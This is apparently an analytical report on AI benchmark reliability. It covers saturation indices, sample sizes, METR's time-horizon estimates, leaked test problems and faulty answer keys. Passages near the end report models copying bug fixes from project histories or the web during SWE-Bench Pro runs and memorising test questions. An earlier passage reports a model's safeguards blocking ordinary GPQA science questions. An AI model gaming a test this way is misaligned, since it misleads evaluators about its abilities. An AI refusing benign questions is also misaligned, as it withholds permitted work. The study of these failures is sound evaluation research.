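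Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on this choice. Changing *a* from 0.5 to 1 largely preserved the benchmarks' order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Raising *a* can only lower the index, so the other 49 all moved to a less saturated category. Of the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, 14 were in the top category and would still count as highly saturated after dropping one category. The other 15 would still count only if they stayed in the same category, and at most 11 did. With *a* = 1, therefore, at most 25 benchmarks are highly saturated, and probably far fewer, since even MATH-500's index falls from 0.92 to 0.14.

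That last figure also shows that *a* = 1 isn't simply the correct setting. At that setting, the gap on MATH-500 is 1.4 standard errors, too small for a conventional test to separate the models, yet the index puts the benchmark in the low category. Leaderboards also mix results from different test setups, which adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. The ranking of benchmarks is fairly reliable, but the claim that half of them are saturated depends heavily on where Akhtar and colleagues set the scale.

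The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling because the true ceiling of most tests is unknown, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, a test that its makers refresh regularly, gets an index of 0.99 although the top scores are around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. Their 29 benchmarks therefore include at least one on which the best models still miss about a fifth of the score, which makes the figure poor evidence that half of all tests have no hard problems left.

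### Which tests hold out longest

Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than those with private test sets | Not supported: the 56 public and 4 private tests looked similar |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | Not supported: they were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
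| Human-written tests hold out longer than synthetic or mixed ones | Partly supported: expert-written tests did better at similar ages, but synthetic tests were too new to judge |
| Closed formats such as multiple choice saturate faster than open-ended ones | Not supported: 28 closed and 31 open-ended tests showed no meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Some support for age, none for use once age is taken into account |
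| Tests without templates hold out longer than templated ones | Not supported: the difference between 46 and 14 tests was not significant |

The result on private test sets is the most surprising, because test builders often keep questions secret to make a benchmark last. But it rests on only four benchmarks. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, about one of the four would be expected to saturate instead of two, and no analysis could reliably detect that difference. Secrecy may well protect a test from leaks without stopping models from getting better at the kind of question it contains.

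Age has a modest effect. The share of saturated tests rises from 42.9% of those released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend is not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of problems had the most consistent effects. Part of the effect of the number of problems comes from the formula for the index, which includes that number and so gives a larger test a lower value even if the scores are identical.

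Expert curation is the more plausible safeguard against saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, among the expert-built tests that had resisted it for years. Their scores date from late 2025. A year later, ten models were tied at 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, so careful construction seems to have delayed saturation without preventing it.

### Where the main tests stand in late 2026

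Current scores come mostly from OpenAI and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, compares it with its rivals on mathematics and science tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores up to 20 November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual competition, adds results on ARC-AGI-3 under the stricter setup. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, describes how the company tests models and which benchmarks it has moved to a legacy list.

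| Test | Date | Leading scores | Budget and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 96.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% | Best result at any effort setting (OpenAI) |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Undated | No current score; on the legacy list of Artificial Analysis | None stated |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%, GPT-6 Astra 57.2% | With tools, any effort (OpenAI) |
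| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 (research-level mathematics) | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% | Any effort (OpenAI) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2026 | Ten models at 98.5% | None stated in the results table (ARC Prize) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 95.8%, GPT-6 95.0% | None stated in the results table (ARC Prize) |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% | Model keeps its hidden reasoning between moves (ARC Prize) |
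| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 81.2%, GPT-6.2 70.3% | Model keeps only the notes it chooses to write (Faisal) |

Most of these tests leave little room for improvement. On GPQA Diamond, the top five models in OpenAI's comparison are within 2.3 points of one another. OpenAI gives no scores for the easier tiers of FrontierMath. On Tier 4, the hardest, its percentages would match 40 correct answers for GPT-6 Astra and 36 for Claude Fable 5.1 if the set has 41 problems. Vellum, an AI software company, notes that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison with rivals.

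Humanity's Last Exam is harder to classify. Models still miss about a third of the points, yet three successive Claude models, released between June and September 2026, scored 63.8%, 63.6% and 65.0% with tools. On a test of 2,500 questions, the difference between the highest and lowest scores is about one standard error. Without tools, the same models' scores were more spread out, from 56.6% to 60.9%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by Vellum. The scores with tools may be close together because the models share a weakness, which would be stagnation, or because errors in the answer key put the practical maximum well below 100%. The narrower spread could also be partly chance. Artificial Analysis has moved the full exam to its legacy list and now uses a subset called HLE-Diamond.

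A model can also score low on a nearly saturated test for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for example, block some science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when another Claude model answered the blocked questions, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. This 38-point difference comes from how the blocked questions were handled, so it isn't useful headroom for measuring improvement.

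The budgets behind these scores are mostly vague. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting without giving tokens or cost. ARC Prize discloses more about cost. It states on its *Leaderboard* that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run, although its own runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost considerably more. The same page gives the limit for competition entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Faisal reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, so specialised systems built for small budgets are also approaching the maximum score on that test.

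### A test that kept its headroom for a year

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When the benchmark was introduced in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

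After a year of rapid progress, the best model still failed on more than half of the projects, though it led strong rivals by 20 points. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started even lower, at 0.51%, but reached 100% under the provider adapter in eight months. A very low score at launch therefore does not reliably predict how long a benchmark will take to saturate.

The difference probably has something to do with grading. Freelance work varies widely, and a program cannot easily tell whether a client would accept it, so developers have less automatic feedback to train on. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is a game with a precise score. The difficulty of grading also makes the *Remote Labor Index* awkward for measuring test-time scaling, because every compute budget on the curve requires a new round of judgments on finished projects. The index is good evidence that not all benchmarks have saturated, but it is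 weaker evidence against the narrower worry that hard problems with easily checked answers are becoming scarce.

### Saturation flattens the expensive end first

A saturated test loses its value unevenly across budgets. The earlier test had equal numbers of problems at success rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Suppose a second model's success rates are ten times as high and a third's are a hundred times as high, capped at 1. With a perfect checker, expected coverage is as follows.

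| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% | 100% |
| Second model | 28% | 44% | 68% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Third model | 53% | 69% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going from 1 attempt to 10 adds 16 points for every model. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 23 points for the first model, 9 for the second and nothing for the third, because better models have no unsolved problems left after fewer attempts.

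Comparisons between models have the same problem. The second model leads the first by 25 points with a single attempt, by 9 points with 10,000 attempts and not at all with 100,000. Someone who compared them only at the largest budget would conclude that the second model was no better.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows a similar pattern across effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. Under the standard harness, the score rises from 38.6% at medium effort to 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. Under the provider adapter, the scores at those three settings are 98.4%, 99.9% and 98.6%. With the same model and games, more reasoning adds 24 points in the first setup and practically none in the second.

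These results don't form a scaling curve in the strict sense, because the effort setting does not track total compute. Under the standard harness, the maximum-effort run cost about $26,000 and the medium-effort run about $48,000, since the model finished the games in fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. A plot of score against cost would therefore slope downward. The comparison still shows how a ceiling can hide the effect of a setting that matters a lot at lower scores.

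Published tables therefore make tests look more saturated than they are for some purposes, because the best result at any effort setting usually comes from the part of the curve that saturates first. A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond at its best setting may score much lower under a tight token limit, where evaluators could still measure a rising curve. That curve would show how little compute the model needs for problems it can already solve, but not whether a hundred times more compute would let it solve new ones.

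ARC Prize notes on its leaderboard that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. The ceiling makes this pattern hard to interpret on ARC-AGI-1, where ten models share the same top score, because scores there would level off even if the models kept benefiting from more thinking.

### When saturation means that the task is solved

Saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is valid and models get nearly everything right, the curve may be flat because they can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself and treat it as a problem only when close scores hide remaining weaknesses.

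The reply is strongest for tests with exact answers. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the saturation index to tests of mathematics, programming, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores, as solved tasks should. All but one of the writing tests were also highly saturated, but most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum.

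Majumdar's explanation is that writing has a lower ceiling because readers disagree about what is good, and no model can remove that disagreement. This is plausible, but the scores alone do not establish it. Scores would also cluster below the maximum if the models shared a weakness or if the grader were too crude to detect improvements. It is therefore difficult to tell whether models have reached the highest achievable score on writing tests or have stalled below it.

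A near-perfect score shows only that a model can do the task in the test. GPQA Diamond tests whether a model can choose the right answer to a difficult science question, which is a small part of doing science. GPT-6.2 has solved the ARC-AGI-3 games when it can carry its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but it still falls short otherwise.

The reply implies that some flat test-time compute curves are accurate. Someone who needs answers to questions like those in GPQA Diamond has little reason to pay for much more reasoning once the score levels off near 100%. But a company deciding whether to spend a hundred times as much on an unsolved research problem can't rely on that person's experience.

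## How many problems a reliable measurement needs

A test with plenty of headroom can still give a misleading scaling curve if it has too few problems. The average score on a finite set only estimates *G(B)*, and the part of the error due to chance is called sampling error.

Chance enters in two ways. The test builder may have drawn unusually easy or hard problems, and the model may have been lucky or unlucky on the ones it got. If the builder draws *n* problems at random and the model attempts each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

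$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right],$$

where *p*ᵢ is the model's success rate on problem *i*. The term Var(*p*ᵢ) reflects how much success rates differ between problems, and the other term reflects luck in the attempts. Extra attempts shrink only the luck.

With one attempt per problem, the bracket equals *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average success rate. For 30 problems and an average of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 95% interval extends about 18 points either way, so a model that scores 50% could plausibly have a true average from 32% to 68%.

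Repetition narrows that interval by an amount that depends on how the success rates are spread across the problems. The table shows three sets of 30 problems, each with an average success rate of 50%.

| Success rates in the set | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems at 0.5 | ±18 | ±8 | ±3 | 0 |
| A third at 0, a third at 0.5, a third at 1 | ±18 | ±15 | ±15 | ±15 |
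| Half at 0, half at 1 | ±18 | ±18 | ±18 | ±18 |

The middle row resembles METR's description of GPT-5 on software tasks of about two hours. On a set like that, unlimited attempts would reduce the margin by only three points. Someone who cares only about those 30 problems can ignore the variation between them, but people usually want to use a scaling curve to draw conclusions about problems outside the test.

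### AIME and other very small tests

AIME was long a standard test for reasoning models. Each year's two exams contain 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025), Microsoft's account of a small reasoning model, found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored anywhere from 70% to 100% on the same problems in different runs. Even averages of five runs could differ from each other by 5 to 10 percentage points.

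Random variation between attempts is enough to explain both figures. Suppose a model solves each of 30 problems with probability 0.85. Its score then has a standard deviation of 6.5 points from run to run, and the best and worst of 50 runs will typically be about 29 points apart. Two averages of five runs each will differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty.

Abdin and colleagues responded by running AIME 2025 between 50 and 64 times and by adding larger tests. In the example, 50 runs cut the margin of error from chance to about 2 points. But the set has only 30 problems, so next year's exam could give quite a different score.

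Some evaluators in 2026 use both more problems and more attempts, as Hariri and colleagues did with 120 problems and 80 answers to each. METR runs each of its software tasks six to eight times. But some evaluations of the hardest mathematics still use very small sets. GPT-6 Astra's ten-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 is only four problems if the set has 41. Even if Fable solved nothing that Astra missed, the lead would fall short of the usual standard of evidence. When two equally good models attempt each problem once and differ on four, one of them gets all four right one time in eight.

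### Comparing two budgets

A scaling curve often demands more precision than a ranking, because the question is whether a larger budget added a few points. Suppose it raises the true average from 70% to 73%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (statisticians call this 80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each budget gets its own set of problems, the number needed per budget is

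$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.73\times0.27)}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}550.$$

Few benchmarks with hard problems are anywhere near that size, and the evaluator would need two such sets.

Using the same problems at both budgets brings the number down sharply. Suppose the model solves 5% of the problems only with the larger budget and 2% only with the smaller one, either through bad luck or because longer reasoning led it away from a right answer. Then

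$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.07-0.03^2)}{0.03^2}\approx 600.$$

This paired design helps because an unusually easy set of problems raises both scores, so the difference between them changes little. With separate sets, one budget might get the easier problems, and the evaluator has to account for that possibility.

Only problems whose result changes with the larger budget are evidence that it makes a difference. A set of 600 would contain about 42 of them, 30 newly solved and 12 newly failed. If the test builder could find problems close enough to the model's limit that half of the results changed, in the same ratio of newly solved to newly failed, about 80 problems would be enough. That set would measure the larger budget's effect only on problems near the limit, so the average effect over easier and harder problems would need a separate estimate.

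The estimate of 600 problems is somewhat optimistic because it relies on luck rarely changing a result. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a third of the set, as in the middle row of the table, two runs at the same budget will disagree on about 17% of problems. With 10% newly solved and 7% newly failed, the evaluator needs about 1,500 problems to detect the same three-point rise. Repeated attempts work well here because pairing has removed most of the variation between problems, and luck is a large part of what remains.

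### METR's time horizon

METR's estimates for software tasks show what happens when a test with a respectable total runs short of problems near the limit. For each model, METR fits the curve

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the time a task takes a human expert and *p* is the model's chance of success. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. The method treats human time as a measure of difficulty.

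METR's note on its modelling choices describes how it calculates the interval from its results. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that twenty variations on one theme do not count as twenty separate tests. METR then draws families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. If a few tasks have a large influence, the horizon will vary widely depending on whether those tasks are drawn.

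In January 2026 METR (2026) released an enlarged suite called Time Horizon 1.1.

| | Original suite (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR timed with humans | 6 | 5 |

Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short ones that recent models nearly always solve, and none takes longer than 30 hours. The suite has about as few long tasks as AIME has problems. Other lengths have also had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only six tasks between two and four hours in the original suite, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

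The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of them were guesses. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that Joel Becker, also of METR, said adding or removing one task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours, the figure Becker recalled for the same model, to 8 or 20 hours.

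The interval is wide partly because the curve has a shallow slope. METR's results give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6 when combined with the 12-hour figure. At that slope, a 15-point error in the success rate near the horizon moves the horizon by a factor of nearly three. The table showed a 15-point margin for 30 problems even with unlimited attempts, so an interval about this wide is to be expected.

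The interval's upper bound is further from the estimate than its lower bound because the suite has no 66-hour tasks for the model to fail, so the fitted curve extrapolates beyond the longest task.

Results on easy tasks can also distort the estimate. METR's note describes an experiment that changed every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on short tasks had made the curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve could fall more steeply.

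Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from five machine-learning tasks, on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's researcher suspected that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

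Better statistics can recover some precision. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, comparing ways of fitting the curve by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Using the same slope for all models did better than using a separate slope for each on 11 of 12 measures. There are evidently too few data to estimate each model's slope separately. But a shared slope can't make up for the missing results on long tasks.

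By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR posted its notice about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The 16-hour limit is well below the length of the longest task, presumably because an estimate needs a fair number of tasks longer than the horizon as well as shorter ones.

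A horizon at 99% reliability is out of reach for a different reason. According to METR's note on the limits of the method, measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. A model with a true success rate of 99% has only a 5% chance of solving 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score on fewer tasks would not establish that its success rate was above 99%. Ten ranges of lengths would take 3,000 tasks, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

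### Whether the trend survives

METR's note on limits argues that METR's main finding is how fast horizons grow, and that the growth rate does not need precise points, so it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was half a second or three seconds. The arithmetic supports this. Going from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 takes a little over 14 doublings, so a factor-of-two error at one end changes the total by one doubling, or about 7%.

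*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the claim by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Both findings can hold because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

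This check varied the human times, not the choice of tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January 2026, the recent trend moved more.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times on both |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 and 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 and 17 times |

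The two suites' trends since 2019 agree partly because METR did not run the three earliest models on the new suite and used their old estimates for both trends. Measured progress since 2023 is noticeably faster on the new suite, though METR also re-estimated fewer models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, concluded that growth had risen from about 3 times a year before 2024 to about 10 times a year. Both suites support a speed-up, but its size depends a good deal on which tasks METR included.

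An error that grows with task length would also change the slope. METR timed humans on only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and its researchers estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates were consistently too high, recent progress would look faster than it was. Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, raised this concern, according to the note on limits. ErnestScribbler similarly suggests that stronger programmers may have taken on the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR.

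The reply fails for the newest models. The estimated horizon slightly more than doubled in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans more than three and a half doublings. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because the models attempt the same tasks, but METR's author still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The long-run exponential trend is well supported, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it, but in the spring of 2026 nobody could tell from these data whether it had just steepened.

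### Where the added tasks helped

METR's enlargement of the suite also gives a rough test of which tasks matter for precision. The last two columns of the table below show the top of each model's interval divided by the bottom, so a smaller number means a more precise estimate.

| Model | Horizon in minutes, original suite | Horizon in minutes, Time Horizon 1.1 | Width, original | Width, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
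| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | 11.5 | 4.3 |

The total number of tasks rose by 34%, but this does not easily explain how the intervals changed, since it should have narrowed them all by a similar, modest amount. The interval for Opus 4.5 shrank a lot, the one for o3 shrank a little, and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not shrink at all. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon of the four, so its estimate depended most on long tasks, whose number had more than doubled. The comparison covers only four models, and METR also revised or removed some tasks.

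The improvement did not last. Three weeks after releasing the new suite, METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart, and the top of Opus 4.6's interval was more than 12 times the bottom. The suite still had 228 tasks, but few of them were near the limit of what the model could do.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extended the range again with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the 131 and 89 days measured on the January suite, so the faster recent growth has held up on a set with much longer tasks. A working week is longer than any task in the January suite. The precision of the new figure depends on how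 many of the added tasks take around 40 hours or more, and on how well METR knows their human times.

Those times are expensive to get. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Nguyen and Fithian put the usual number at about four attempts per task, so 30 such tasks would cost nearly $1 million. METR could add hundreds of ten-minute tasks for much less, but they would barely narrow the interval for a model that already solves almost all of them.

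## Leaked problems and faulty answer keys

Adding problems to a benchmark narrows the margin of error only if the problems are valid. A problem is a poor measure of ability if the model has already seen the answer, or if a faulty answer key causes correct work to be marked wrong. Contamination is a model's exposure to test problems or their answers, during training or through search during the test. The noise ceiling is the highest score a correct solver could reach, given errors in the answer key or the grader.

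### How each fault bends the curve

Suppose a larger budget raises a model's true score from 20% to 60%, and the model has memorised 30% of the problems. It gets those right even at the smallest budget, because recalling an answer takes very little computation. If the leaked problems are otherwise typical, the evaluator measures

$$0.30+0.70\times0.20=44\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.30+0.70\times0.60=72\%.$$

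The curve starts 24 points too high, and the gain shrinks from 40 points to 28.

Faulty keys lower the score instead. The table shows what an evaluator would see for a hypothetical model whose true failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute, in two separate cases: 30% of the problems have leaked, or 10% of the keys reject every correct answer.

| Relative compute | True failure rate | 30% of problems leaked | 10% of keys faulty |
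|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 28% | 46% |
| 10 | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| 100 | 10% | 7% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3.5% | 14.5% |

The leak multiplies the failure rate by 0.7 at every budget, so the measured rate still halves with each tenfold increase in compute, and a plot on logarithmic axes would still have the right slope. Faulty keys create a minimum failure rate of 10% that no amount of compute can remove. The last tenfold increase halves the true failure rate but lowers the measured rate by less than a quarter, which looks like diminishing returns to compute.

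In practice, a model that has partly memorized a leaked solution may reproduce it only in some attempts or after long reasoning, which makes the curve steeper. The leak changes little if the model would have solved the problems anyway. A model also sometimes matches a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

### Evidence that models remember test problems

One way to detect memorisation is to show a model only part of a question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model, this way on MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each question, the model accurately reconstructed the rest for more than half of them. Given 80%, it answered 63.8% of the questions correctly.

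The reconstructions are the stronger evidence of memorisation, because a good solver can sometimes guess what a question will ask after reading four-fifths of it but cannot work out the exact wording of the rest. The same tests also pointed to memorisation of AIME 2024 and gave similar results for the later Qwen3 models. Small models' near-complete coverage on MATH-500 may therefore be partly due to memorisation.

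Another approach compares old exams with a new one. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 problems from 2025, averaging five runs. All nine models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, scored lower on the 2025 exam.

A leak would produce that result, since the older problems had been online for years. But the 2025 exam may also have been harder than the average of the previous four decades. The agreement among nine models doesn't rule this out, because they all answered the same 30 problems and an unusually hard set would lower all nine scores. Results from human contestants would help separate the explanations, since each year's students saw the problems for the first time.

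Similar doubts apply to programming tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Some of that gap is probably due to memorisation, but exercises that appear all over the internet also tend to be simple.

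Developers acknowledge the risk themselves. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 reports scores on three SWE-bench tests, with a footnote saying that the company's memorisation screens flagged some of the problems. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reports a SWE-Bench Pro score with a similar warning.

FrontierMath allows a more direct check, because OpenAI has the solutions to only some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1 to 3 of the original version, OpenAI had all 290 private problems but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. The ten-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is compatible with both no leak and a 20-point advantage.

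On Tier 4 the difference was reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports nearly the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% and 50%. Training on the available solutions should have produced the opposite result. But the held-back problems may be easier, which could hide a modest leak. These comparisons give no sign that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but they are too small to rule it out.

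### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find a solution that it never saw in training, and a larger compute budget gives it more chances to look. This kind of contamination can make scores rise with test-time compute even when reasoning contributes nothing to the increase.

Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems by reasoning, whatever its budget. Solutions to 30% of the problems are also online, and each search for one has a 5% chance of finding it. The model scores about 41% with 1 search per problem, 47% with 10, and 58% with 100. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would attribute the 17-point gain to longer reasoning.

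Coding tests are especially exposed to leaks because their tasks often come from public projects that have since fixed the bug. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined how models solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the web or the project's version history in 63% of its successful attempts, according to a summary by Hyrax (2026). When Cursor sealed that history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount.

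Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of the original score, or about 55 of 87 points, but the score fell only 14 points when retrieval became difficult. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, though it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. Part of the 14-point fall may also come from losing access to documentation that a human programmer would be allowed to consult.

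Cursor's comparison shows that retrieval raises the score, but measuring its effect on a scaling curve would require both sealed and open runs at several compute budgets. If the open curve rises faster, the difference is the part of the apparent scaling that depends on access to the answers.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories.

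Some cases are borderline. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding relevant literature is a real research skill, so calling this cheating would be harsh. But the problem took less reasoning than its author intended, so its difficulty rating was wrong.

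### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a fault or a requested change in a real software project, and the project's own tests grade the model's code. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up subset of an earlier benchmark. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

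OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) blamed the dataset for much of the slowdown and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI had reviewed the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. It also raised the problem of models that had trained on the solutions.

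Multiplying the two percentages gives 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If a correct solver failed all of those tasks, the noise ceiling would be about 84%. When the best models scored 74.9%, they would have had only about 9 points left to gain, and they gained 6 of those in half a year. The apparent slowdown would have been fairly rapid progress on the few valid problems still unsolved.

SWE-Bench Pro was the recommended replacement for five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on the public tasks had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

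The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the models' attempts and the grading tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all tasks audited. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the total.

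Many of the faults cause correct work to fail. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions omit requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered inadequate checking the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the process based on AI agents.

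The 30% estimate depends on the automated filter. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so any faults in those tasks would raise the estimate. But the engineers saw only tasks already flagged as suspicious, which may have made them more likely to find fault. OpenAI had them judge each task before reading the filter's analysis, which should have reduced this bias.

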